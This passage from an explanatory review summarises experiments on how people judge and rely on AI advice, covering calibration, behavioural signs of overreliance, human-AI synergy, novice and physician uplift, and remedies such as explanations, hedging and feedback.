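In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people saw answers worded as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a chatbot that accurately reports its uncertainty.

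The table gives two measures for each model. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's internal confidence | 10 points | 15 points | 14 points |
| Calibration error, people reading ordinary explanations | 26 points | 29 points | 17 points |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 15 points | 23 points | 11 points |
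| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did after reading ordinary explanations. Matching the explanations' wording to that confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in AUC, a measure of how well right and wrong answers are told apart. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the models' answers.

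Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones. The average AUC across the three models was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people judged the explanations partly by superficial features such as length.

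Some features of the design probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which made the sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed 22 percentage points overconfident. The researchers also told the models which answer to defend in the ordinary explanations, which probably made those explanations express less doubt.

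The benefit of matched wording may be somewhat overstated too, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-offs that worked best on the same data they used to measure it. With GPT-3.5, "not sure" covered confidence up to 65%, and "sure" covered anything above 75%. The AUC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.69 for the chosen ones, but this was still higher than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

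### Why spotting errors matters for complementarity

People who can't tell right advice from wrong can change only how often they agree with the model. If the model is mostly accurate, rejecting its answers at random will lose them more right answers than they gain.

In this example, a model gets 70 of the earlier 100 questions right, and a person rejects the 20 answers they trust least. The table is based on the same bell-curve assumption as before, and on the generous assumption that the person knows the right answer whenever the model is wrong.

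| AUC | Wrong answers among the 20 rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 6.0 | 62 |
| 0.59 (people reading GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations) | 8.0 | 66 |
| 0.62 (people in the LSAT studies) | 8.7 | 67 |
| 0.69 (people reading GPT-3.5's matched wording) | 10.4 | 71 |
| 0.75 (GPT-3.5's internal confidence) | 12.0 | 74 |

At 0.62, most of the answers the person rejects are right, so they score lower than the model even though they can correct every error they find. They would score higher if they rechecked those 20 answers and overrode the model only where they found a mistake.

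Spotting a doubtful answer doesn't make people more accurate if they don't know the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and their accuracy was slightly below the model's, at 51% compared with 52% for GPT-3.5 and 45% compared with 47% for PaLM 2. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording improved their judgement of the model but didn't make their own answers more accurate.

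This result is less surprising for four-option questions. A novice who rejects the model's answer has to guess among the other three, which helps only if the model's answer has less than a 25% chance of being right. But the model always assigns at least 25% to the option it rates most likely, so if its confidence is well calibrated, a novice should never switch. A warning that the model is unsure is more useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask someone else or leave the question blank.

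Koch cites an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on the AI too little. To judge well when to accept advice, people therefore need a realistic view of both their own ability and the model's.

### Signs of overreliance in chat logs

People may also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI on simple tasks more often than people's stated preferences had suggested, and there was no evidence that it saved time or effort. Records of what people do might therefore be a better guide to their reliance on AI than questionnaires.

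*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people using a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers measured overreliance by how much the planted errors affected the final work. They then used a program to group similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity and looked for groups linked to high or low overreliance.

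They found five patterns:

- When planning the trip, people who overrelied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- In the summary and trip tasks, some people who relied less began by reading the task carefully before turning to the chatbot.
- When ranking items, people who overrelied went back to the chatbot for each choice. Others read its reply once and then completed the ranking themselves.
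- When summarising, people who overrelied moved quickly to large blocks of text, while others made small changes to particular words and sentences.
- Nine people who overrelied on the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer anyway.

In the last pattern, people noticed a possible problem but asked the chatbot that had made the error to resolve it. One participant asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The researchers had told the chatbot to defend the wrong ranking they had planted, so asking it again was no real check. A search engine or a textbook could have given an independent answer.

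These signs are far from enough to build a working detector. The program found 154 groups of behaviour, the researchers kept some of them, and only 18 of those were clearly linked to high or low overreliance. One of the 18 included just seven people. Liu and colleagues say that they have too little data to build a predictive model, and that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour. The link also results partly from how overreliance was measured, because anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error into their final work and leaves the error in counts as overreliant.

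*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) looked for warning signs in 500 conversations between students and AI. Students ignored the AI's guidance in 49% of cases and asked directly for the answer in 18%. The same students wrote messages that were 36% to 96% shorter during assessments than at other times. These figures suggest students wanted answers quickly, but they don't show whether the AI's answers were wrong or whether students accepted them.

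Whether copying and pasting helps or harms depends on the task. Copying a full exam question into a chatbot makes a right answer more likely, but someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a report without reading it can spread an error.

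## Who gains most from the help?

People who do badly on reasoning questions without help tend to gain the most from a chatbot, but they still score lower than people who do well without help. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) reached this conclusion in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* by separately estimating how well each of 667 people solves problems alone and with AI.

Ordinary scores can't separate people's ability alone from their ability with a chatbot if the questions differ in difficulty. Someone who answers 6 out of 10 easy questions correctly alone and 6 out of 10 hard ones correctly with a chatbot gets the same score both times, but did better with the chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together.

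### How item response theory works

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that exam designers use to compare people who answered different questions, or "items". In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A simplified version of Riedl and Weidmann's model adds a term for working with AI:

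ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = θ + *g* − *d*

*P* is the chance of a right answer, *P* / (1 − *P*) is the odds, and ln is the natural logarithm. θ (theta) is the person's solo ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *g* is what the chatbot adds for that person, which is zero when the person works alone. Riedl and Weidmann use κ (kappa) for the person's total ability with AI, which is θ + *g* here.

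Suppose someone with an ability of 0 tries a question with a difficulty of 1. Without the chatbot, the right-hand side is −1, so the odds of a right answer are e to the power of −1, or 0.37, which is a 27% chance. If the chatbot adds 1.5, the right-hand side becomes 0.5 and the chance rises to 62%. The table shows the effect of the same 1.5 in other cases.

| | θ − *d* | Alone | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
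| Question far below the person's level | 2 | 88% | 97% | 9 points |
| Question at the person's level | 0 | 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| Question somewhat above it | −1 | 27% | 62% | 35 points |
| Question far above it | −4 | 2% | 8% | 6 points |

The chatbot is equally helpful in every row by the model's measure, but the gain ranges from 6 to 35 percentage points. When weaker solvers gain more points than stronger ones, part of the difference may therefore come from this arithmetic rather than from how they use the chatbot. The formula also ignores guessing, which would raise the lowest scores to about 25% on a four-option question.

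The abilities and difficulties aren't known beforehand, so a program estimates them all together by finding the values that best account for who got which questions right. Riedl and Weidmann used a Bayesian version, in which they assumed at the start that most people are fairly close to average and departed from that assumption only as far as a person's answers justified.

### Are these new data?

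The answers in Riedl and Weidmann's study almost certainly come from ChatBench. Both studies used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and the models working alone got the same scores. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a company's blog post about Riedl and Weidmann's study, reports 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. Averaging ChatBench's letter-only scores over all 396 questions gives the same figures. ChatBench's main study had 650 participants, while Riedl and Weidmann's had 667, but ChatBench's released data also include trial runs and people who didn't finish, which may explain the difference.

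Riedl and Weidmann's results therefore come from a second analysis of the same experiment, so their agreement with Chang and colleagues isn't independent confirmation.

According to Riedl and Weidmann, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. They call this "synergy", but it counts as augmentation here because the comparison is with people alone. Both estimates are larger than the differences in raw scores. Averaged over ChatBench's questions, people scored 20 points higher with GPT-4o than without it, and 9 to 12 points higher with Llama.

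The likely reason is that the 29 and 23 points are estimates adjusted for ability and question difficulty. If they describe a typical person on a typical question, they correspond to the middle rows of the table, where gains are largest. A raw average also includes questions so easy or so hard for people that the chatbot can't add much. Differences in which participants each analysis included may also contribute.

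People using Llama had a raw score between 69% and 73%. GPT-4o working alone scored about the same, 71%, when it had to reply with a single letter. When it could reply in its own words, it scored 87% on the same questions, at least 14 points higher than people using Llama. The blog post makes the bolder claim that people using Llama beat GPT-4o working alone, but it compares a 78% score for those people, which appears to be an adjusted estimate, with GPT-4o's raw letter-only score.

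### Weaker solvers and harder questions

Riedl and Weidmann found that people with low solo ability improved the most with AI, but people with high solo ability still scored highest with it. The blog post's title suggests that the smartest people may be the worst at working with AI, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

Gains were also larger on harder questions. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) gives figures from a later version of the study. People answered incorrectly alone but correctly with AI on 17% to 19% of the easiest questions and 31% to 38% of the hardest.

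Hard questions may show a larger gain because people get more of them wrong on their own, even if the chatbot is no better at correcting those mistakes. Suppose people alone get 75% of the easiest questions right and 25% of the hardest. Suppose also that, with the chatbot, 18% of all answers to the easiest questions change from wrong to right, as do 35% of all answers to the hardest. The chatbot has then helped correct 72% of the mistakes on the easiest questions (18 out of 25), but only 47% on the hardest (35 out of 75).

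The estimates of individual ability also rest on few answers. ChatBench participants who went directly to the AI answered only three questions alone. Someone who gets half of such questions right on average will get all three wrong one time in eight. They would then look like a weak solver, and would probably do better on the next questions even without a chatbot. The Bayesian method reduces this problem by keeping estimates based on little evidence close to the average, but it can't make up for the missing data. Participants who answered before using the AI tried nine more questions alone, so their solo ability is easier to estimate.

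The evidence that solo ability and ability with AI differ is stronger, because it uses everyone's answers together. Riedl and Rosas report that a model with two separate abilities predicted answers much better than a model with one. The difference was about five times the uncertainty in the comparison. The two abilities can still be related. A good mathematician is likely to do better than a poor one with or without a chatbot, but the gap between them may change.

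Riedl and Rosas also examined questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. People still did better on these with the chatbot than alone, by 0.80 on the statistical model's scale, which would raise a 30% chance of a right answer to 49%. People who gained a lot on these questions also tended to gain a lot on questions the AI could solve. Riedl and Rosas conclude that people were doing more than copying the AI's answers.

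How much this proves depends on what "couldn't solve" means. If Riedl and Weidmann classified questions by the letter-only scores, the chatbot could have answered many of the "unsolvable" questions in an ordinary conversation, and users could have copied its answers. Classifying the questions by free-text scores would be a much better test.

### Does it help to think about what the chatbot knows?

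Riedl and Weidmann examined whether *theory of mind*, or perspective-taking, might explain why some people did better with AI than others. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. With a chatbot, that means considering what it has been told and what it might have misunderstood.

They looked for signs of perspective-taking in what people wrote to the chatbot. The blog post's examples include telling the chatbot "I'm a beginner in physics", asking whether it could be wrong, and explaining that a reply wasn't what the user meant. A user who types "answer this question" without including the question shows little perspective-taking.

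People who showed more perspective-taking did better with AI but no better alone. Each person's perspective-taking also varied between questions, and they got better replies from the AI on questions where they showed more of it. Education and general intelligence can't explain this second result, because they don't change from one question to the next.

The result fits what Chang and colleagues found in the conversations, where users often left out a fact the model needed. A user who thinks about what information the chatbot lacks is more likely to include that fact. If this is how perspective-taking helps, it should matter less to someone who can paste in the whole question, which ChatBench users couldn't do.

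But the link between perspective-taking and accuracy could also run the other way, because perspective-taking was judged from messages in the same conversations that produced the answers. Someone who understands a question well may find it easier to explain and may also be more likely to get it right. The perspective-taking ratings may also partly measure how complete the messages are.

Riedl and Rosas report that people who showed no perspective-taking got no benefit from AI, but the data are too uncertain to show this. The estimate is close to zero, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 0.70, so the chatbot could have done anything from cutting these people's odds of a right answer by more than half to doubling them.

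The skill can be taught, according to the blog post, whose publisher sells a tool for assessing how people work with AI. Researchers could test this by training a random half of the participants to give the chatbot the information it needs, then comparing the two groups' accuracy. Asking better questions would only help people get a good reply. How they use it also depends on other traits, such as how much they trust AI.

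### Novices with advanced biology questions

The ChatBench questions were mostly at school or early university level. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested people on much harder material, in an area where knowledge can be used for good or harm. It measured *uplift*, meaning how much better people do with language models than with the internet alone.

As mentioned earlier, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or to about three and a half times its original level. The paper describes this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%.

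Novices could score this low and still do better than guessing. Many questions had between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counted as right only if the person picked out every true one. With 10 statements there are 1,024 combinations, so a random guess would almost never be right.

Novices with models scored higher than novices without them on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, where everyone received a key published source at the start, the two groups scored about the same (53% with models and 58% without). The researchers think the models had less to add because everyone already had the source, but they also report problems with how they ran this set.

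Experts had answered four of the sets without models. Novices with models beat them on three, including one by 28% to 22%, but experts stayed ahead on the fourth, by 33% to 25%. So a novice with a model can outscore an expert without one on some tests, though we can't tell from these comparisons how the same novice would do against an expert who also had a model. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, which may explain part of the novices' lead.

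The best model alone usually scored higher than the novices who used the models. On one set, the models scored about 60% and the novices 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But some participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Because participants could find the questions online, the result is weak evidence that novices and models do better together.

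Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which fits the earlier arithmetic for cases where the model is far more accurate than the person. But 83% tried to check the models' answers. Both groups were also overconfident. When novices with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models.

The study's main weakness is that only ten people answered the question sets. They came from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, and they worked on many questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. That design compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. But ten people can't represent everyone without biology training, and some had experience testing or prompting language models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did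 the longer tasks, which required programming.

### What this means for judging misuse risk

A model's own score is a poor measure of how much it would help someone cause harm. It can overstate the help, because a novice may not get the model's best answer or may reject it. It can also understate the help, because a person with hours to spend can compare several models, look things up and try again. The score also leaves out what the person could have done without the model.

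Two models can each score 60% on different tests yet help novices by different amounts. On the first test, novices might score 10% with the internet alone and 40% with the model, a gain of 30 points. On the second, they might score 45% with the internet alone and 50% with the model, a gain of 5 points. Measuring these gains requires an experiment that includes a group without the model.

A large gain on questions doesn't measure practical skill. All the tasks in the novice study were digital. A question describes a problem clearly and has an answer that someone can mark, while a person in a laboratory has to handle equipment, notice that something has gone wrong and work out why. They may have to repeat a step many times before it works. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices who used language models more did not perform better. That trial tested different people on different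 tasks, so it doesn't contradict the gains on questions, but it shows why those gains can't replace a practical test.

### Physicians with a language model

Physicians begin with far more relevant knowledge than these novices. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. Each had an hour for up to six written cases, and graders scored both their reasoning and their diagnoses.

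Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians who used GPT-4 therefore gained little from a system that did much better than physicians on these cases. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote its prompts, so some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it may come from better prompting rather than from physicians rejecting good advice.

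A second trial had a better result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage the patients in five cases, rather than diagnose them. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with their usual sources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the improvement may come from thinking for longer.

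Both gains are much smaller than the 20 points that GPT-4o's users gained in ChatBench, but the comparison isn't fair because ChatBench participants had no help in the unaided condition, whereas the physicians could consult medical references. The physicians' answers could also earn partial credit, so a 6-point rise isn't the same as getting 6 more questions right out of 100. The results contrast with those of Bean and colleagues, whose lay participants did far worse than the chatbots they consulted. A physician knows which symptoms to mention and can recognise a plausible diagnosis in the reply.

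### Why experts can add more and gain less

Experts have less room to improve than novices because they already know many of the answers the model would give. But they are also more likely to know the right answer when the model is wrong. The table applies the earlier formula for joint accuracy to an invented novice and expert who use a model that scores 80% on its own.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
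| Score alone | 30% | 78% |
| Share of the model's right answers they keep | 90% | 97% |
| Share of the model's errors they correct | 5% | 40% |
| Score with the model | 73% | 86% |
| Gain over working alone | 43 points | 8 points |
| Difference from the model alone | −7 points | +6 points |

The novice gains more than five times as much from the model as the expert does. But the model alone would give better answers than the novice using it, and worse answers than the expert using it. A company would look at the gain over working alone to decide who should receive a chatbot, and at the difference from the model alone to decide who should check its answers.

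The expert's advantage depends on rarely overriding the model's correct answers. If the expert kept only 85% of those answers instead of 97%, they would score 76%, slightly less than they score alone. Experts may be prone to this mistake because they usually have good reason to trust their own judgement and may not notice when a model has become more accurate than they are. The first physician trial is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show how often physicians rejected good advice.

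Neither physician trial tested laypeople on the same cases, and the novice study gave no experts access to models, so these studies can't show how novices' and experts' gains compare. A direct test would give both groups the same questions, with and without the same model, and record how the model does alone.

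## Which ways of giving advice reduce overreliance?

Adding an explanation to an AI's answer usually makes people accept the answer more often, whether it is right or wrong. Giving people sources they can open, or feedback on whether earlier answers were right, looks more promising. Making people think before they see the advice can also help, but it may do more harm than good when the AI is very accurate.

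### The cost when the AI is right

To judge a remedy for overreliance, we need to know how much it raises people's accuracy when the AI is wrong and how much it lowers accuracy when the AI is right. For example, a warning that made people reject every answer would end overreliance, but people would also lose the benefit of the AI's correct answers.

Suppose a remedy for overreliance raises people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions the AI gets wrong and lowers it by 2 points on questions the AI gets right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, people gain 2.5 points overall and lose 1.5, for a net gain of 1 point. If it is right 90% of the time, they gain 1 point and lose 1.8, for a net loss of 0.8. In general, the remedy raises overall accuracy only if the gain on questions the AI gets wrong is more than *p* / (1 − *p*) times the loss on questions it gets right, where *p* is the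 AI's accuracy. That ratio is 3 for an AI that is right 75% of the time, 9 at 90% and 49 at 98%.

A remedy makes people better at telling good advice from bad only if it widens the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. If it cuts these shares from 90% and 80% to 70% and 60%, people have become more sceptical but no better at telling which answers are right.

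### Explanations can persuade without informing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations of an AI's advice. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. In one of their three tasks, people answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the law school admission test. The AI got 65% right, and people in a pilot study got 67%.

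One group saw the AI's choice and its confidence. Other groups also saw a short argument for the AI's top choice, for each of its top two choices, or for one or two choices depending on its confidence. Each group had about 100 people. The researchers adapted the arguments for right answers from the book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves.

People who saw only the AI's choice and its confidence scored higher than the AI alone and about 20% higher, in relative terms, than unaided people. None of the explanations improved on this. Explaining the top choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the overall score barely changed. Even so, 63% of people who saw explanations that varied with the AI's confidence said its help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw its confidence without an explanation.

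The same pattern appeared when people judged whether beer reviews were positive, but not when they judged book reviews. For book reviews, explaining the AI's top choice raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the mistakes and become more careful.

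*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. As described earlier, longer explanations can raise people's confidence without helping them spot errors. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, for example because one sentence contradicted another.

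Clickable sources did better in the same work, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones. This is probably because readers can check an answer against a source, whereas an explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

### Explanations that make checking easy

People may ignore an explanation because checking it takes as much work as answering the question. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. If so, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. That could explain the LSAT result, since only 2% of the participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

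Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance and raised overall accuracy, so any accuracy people lost when the AI was right must have been smaller than what they gained when it was wrong. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace the route themselves. Raising the bonus from $0.01 to $0.50 per maze also reduced overreliance.

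In the version that made errors easiest to see, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though each saw only about three. The group was small, but the result suggests that people don't accept an answer they can see is wrong.

Some exam questions allow a similar check. If a chatbot solves an equation and then substitutes its answer back in, a mistake should show up as two sides that don't match. Arguments about legal or moral questions can't be checked this way. The researchers also wrote ideal explanations for the mazes, showing exactly where the AI went wrong, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that real systems don't provide these.

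### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think about it before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions, in which people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Two comparison groups saw the advice and an explanation straight away, and one of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure.

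For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten and then choose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. The table shows how often people identified it. The last column is an approximation calculated from the other two.

| | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
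| Advice and explanation straight away | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong. People accepted 48% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when they saw the advice straight away. But forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If the same gains and losses applied to a more accurate AI, forcing would start to lower overall accuracy once the AI was right about 80% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

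Even with forcing, wrong advice made people much less accurate. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people without AI got 49% right, 22 points more than people in the forcing groups. The experiment found no significant differences between the three kinds of forcing, so it can't show which works best.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Choosing the design with the best ratings might therefore make overreliance worse.

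Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thought chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For other people, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient alone.

In a more recent test with real chatbots, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer first or go directly to the AI. With GPT-4o, answering first changed joint accuracy by −2 to +3 points depending on the subject, and made no difference on average. With the weaker Llama, people who answered first scored 2 to 6 points higher in every subject, or about 3 points higher on average.

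We'd expect this if answering first helps people catch errors, since Llama makes more of them. But the average difference with Llama is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The consistency across subjects is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people answered all three levels of mathematics. The published scores don't show how often people in each condition accepted wrong advice. For someone using a strong chatbot on exam questions, answering first doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, but there is little sign that it improves it.

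### Asking several AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) reported how 348 people responded to advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three topics: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. They answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

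People with three advisers scored 73.7% on the income task, compared with 70.6% for those with one. The median score on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Scores on the reoffending task didn't differ significantly, and five advisers weren't significantly better than one on any of the three tasks.

Three advisers can help simply because their majority answer is more accurate than a single adviser's when their errors are unrelated, as in the earlier example of three people. These advisers all learned from the same data, so the benefit was probably smaller.

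The next table shows how often people with three advisers gave up their first answer when most of the advisers disagreed with it. The rates for wrong advice are calculated from how often people kept a right answer.

| | Switched to right advice, advisers divided | Switched to right advice, advisers unanimous | Switched to wrong advice, advisers divided | Switched to wrong advice, advisers unanimous |
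|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% | 90% | 40% | 79% |
| Reoffending | 31% | 54% | 25% | 58% |
| Dating | 37% | 59% | 35% | 68% |

Unanimous advisers were far more persuasive, but about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Following them can still be sensible, because a unanimous panel is usually more reliable than a divided one, and in this study it was also more accurate than the participants. A single dissenting adviser made people more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. When five advisers split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy on any task.

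Agreement between advisers is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when they tend to make the same mistakes, as language models from different companies often do. Asking one chatbot the same question three times is likely to be an even weaker check.

Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. But some participants reported feeling pressure from the group, and one described an adviser called William as "a bit pushy".

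### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot's wording can also warn people that its answer may be wrong. In 2024, Kim and colleagues studied first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". Tsuchiya and Baba report that these hedges reduced excessive agreement and overreliance.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 84% for "I am sure it's". Even "I'm pretty sure it's" led to reliance only 52% of the time, compared with 68% for the more neutral "I would answer it's". These figures combine right and wrong answers, so they show that hedges reduce reliance but not whether hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

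Whether hedging helps depends on which answers the model hedges. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and people accept 90% of its confident answers and 4% of its hedged ones. The table shows what happens if it hedges 25 answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 90% | 90% |
| 25 hedges placed at random | 69% | 69% |
| 25 hedges, 15 of them on wrong answers | 79% | 26% |

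Hedging prevents most of the overreliance when the hedges are on answers that are likely to be wrong, although people still reject some right answers. Random hedges only make people reject more advice, right or wrong. As described earlier, on some kinds of question a model's confidence can help identify the answers that are likely to be wrong, but on others it is almost useless.

### When a chatbot asks questions first

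Many users leave out facts a chatbot needs, so a chatbot that asks for them should give better answers. But the questions may also make people check those answers less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before it answered.

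Each person saw three replies, two of which contained a planted mistake that broke one of the stated requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week. People who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time reviewing the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake about a topic the assistant had asked about. They also felt that the assistant had understood them better, but they didn't trust it more in general.

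In ordinary use, a model that asks clarifying questions might still lead people to accept fewer mistakes, because it would make fewer. The experiment couldn't measure that benefit, since the researchers fixed the number of errors in advance. Its tasks also differ from exam questions, which usually contain all the necessary facts, so the user only has to pass them on.

Zheng and colleagues point out that explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. This may be harmless if the source settles the matter, but not if people merely feel reassured by seeing a link.

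### Learning from feedback

People might judge advice better if they found out afterwards whether it was right. Berger and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI. Only ten of those studies had conditions that gave participants the correct answers as they went along. The table shows how the person and AI together compared with whichever did better alone, in Hedges' *g* with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

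| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback and a gain when they did, though the interval for the gain includes zero, so it may not be real. The difference between the two was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience which ones to trust.

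This difference is a reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't show that feedback was the cause, because none of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and not to others. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, and the result for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 comparisons, compared with 148 for explanations without it. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues accounted for other known features of the studies one at a time, but a combination of features or something they didn't measure could still explain it.

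The experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows how such a pattern could arise. They gave people feedback and explanations, and people with the AI were more accurate than either the AI alone or unaided people. But they had chosen questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes such a result more likely. People who got feedback without explanations did just as well, so the explanations can't have been responsible for the result.

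The recent chatbot study by Jones and colleagues, described earlier, gives more direct evidence on feedback. People who learned the right answer after each conversation became much better at telling a reliable model from an unreliable one. This is an easier task than working out which of a single model's answers are wrong.

Feedback also requires someone to know the answer. A student could practise with a chatbot on old exam papers with an answer key, and learn which kinds of question the chatbot gets wrong. Someone asking a chatbot about a new problem at work may never find out whether its advice was right.

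### Better sorting or just less agreement?

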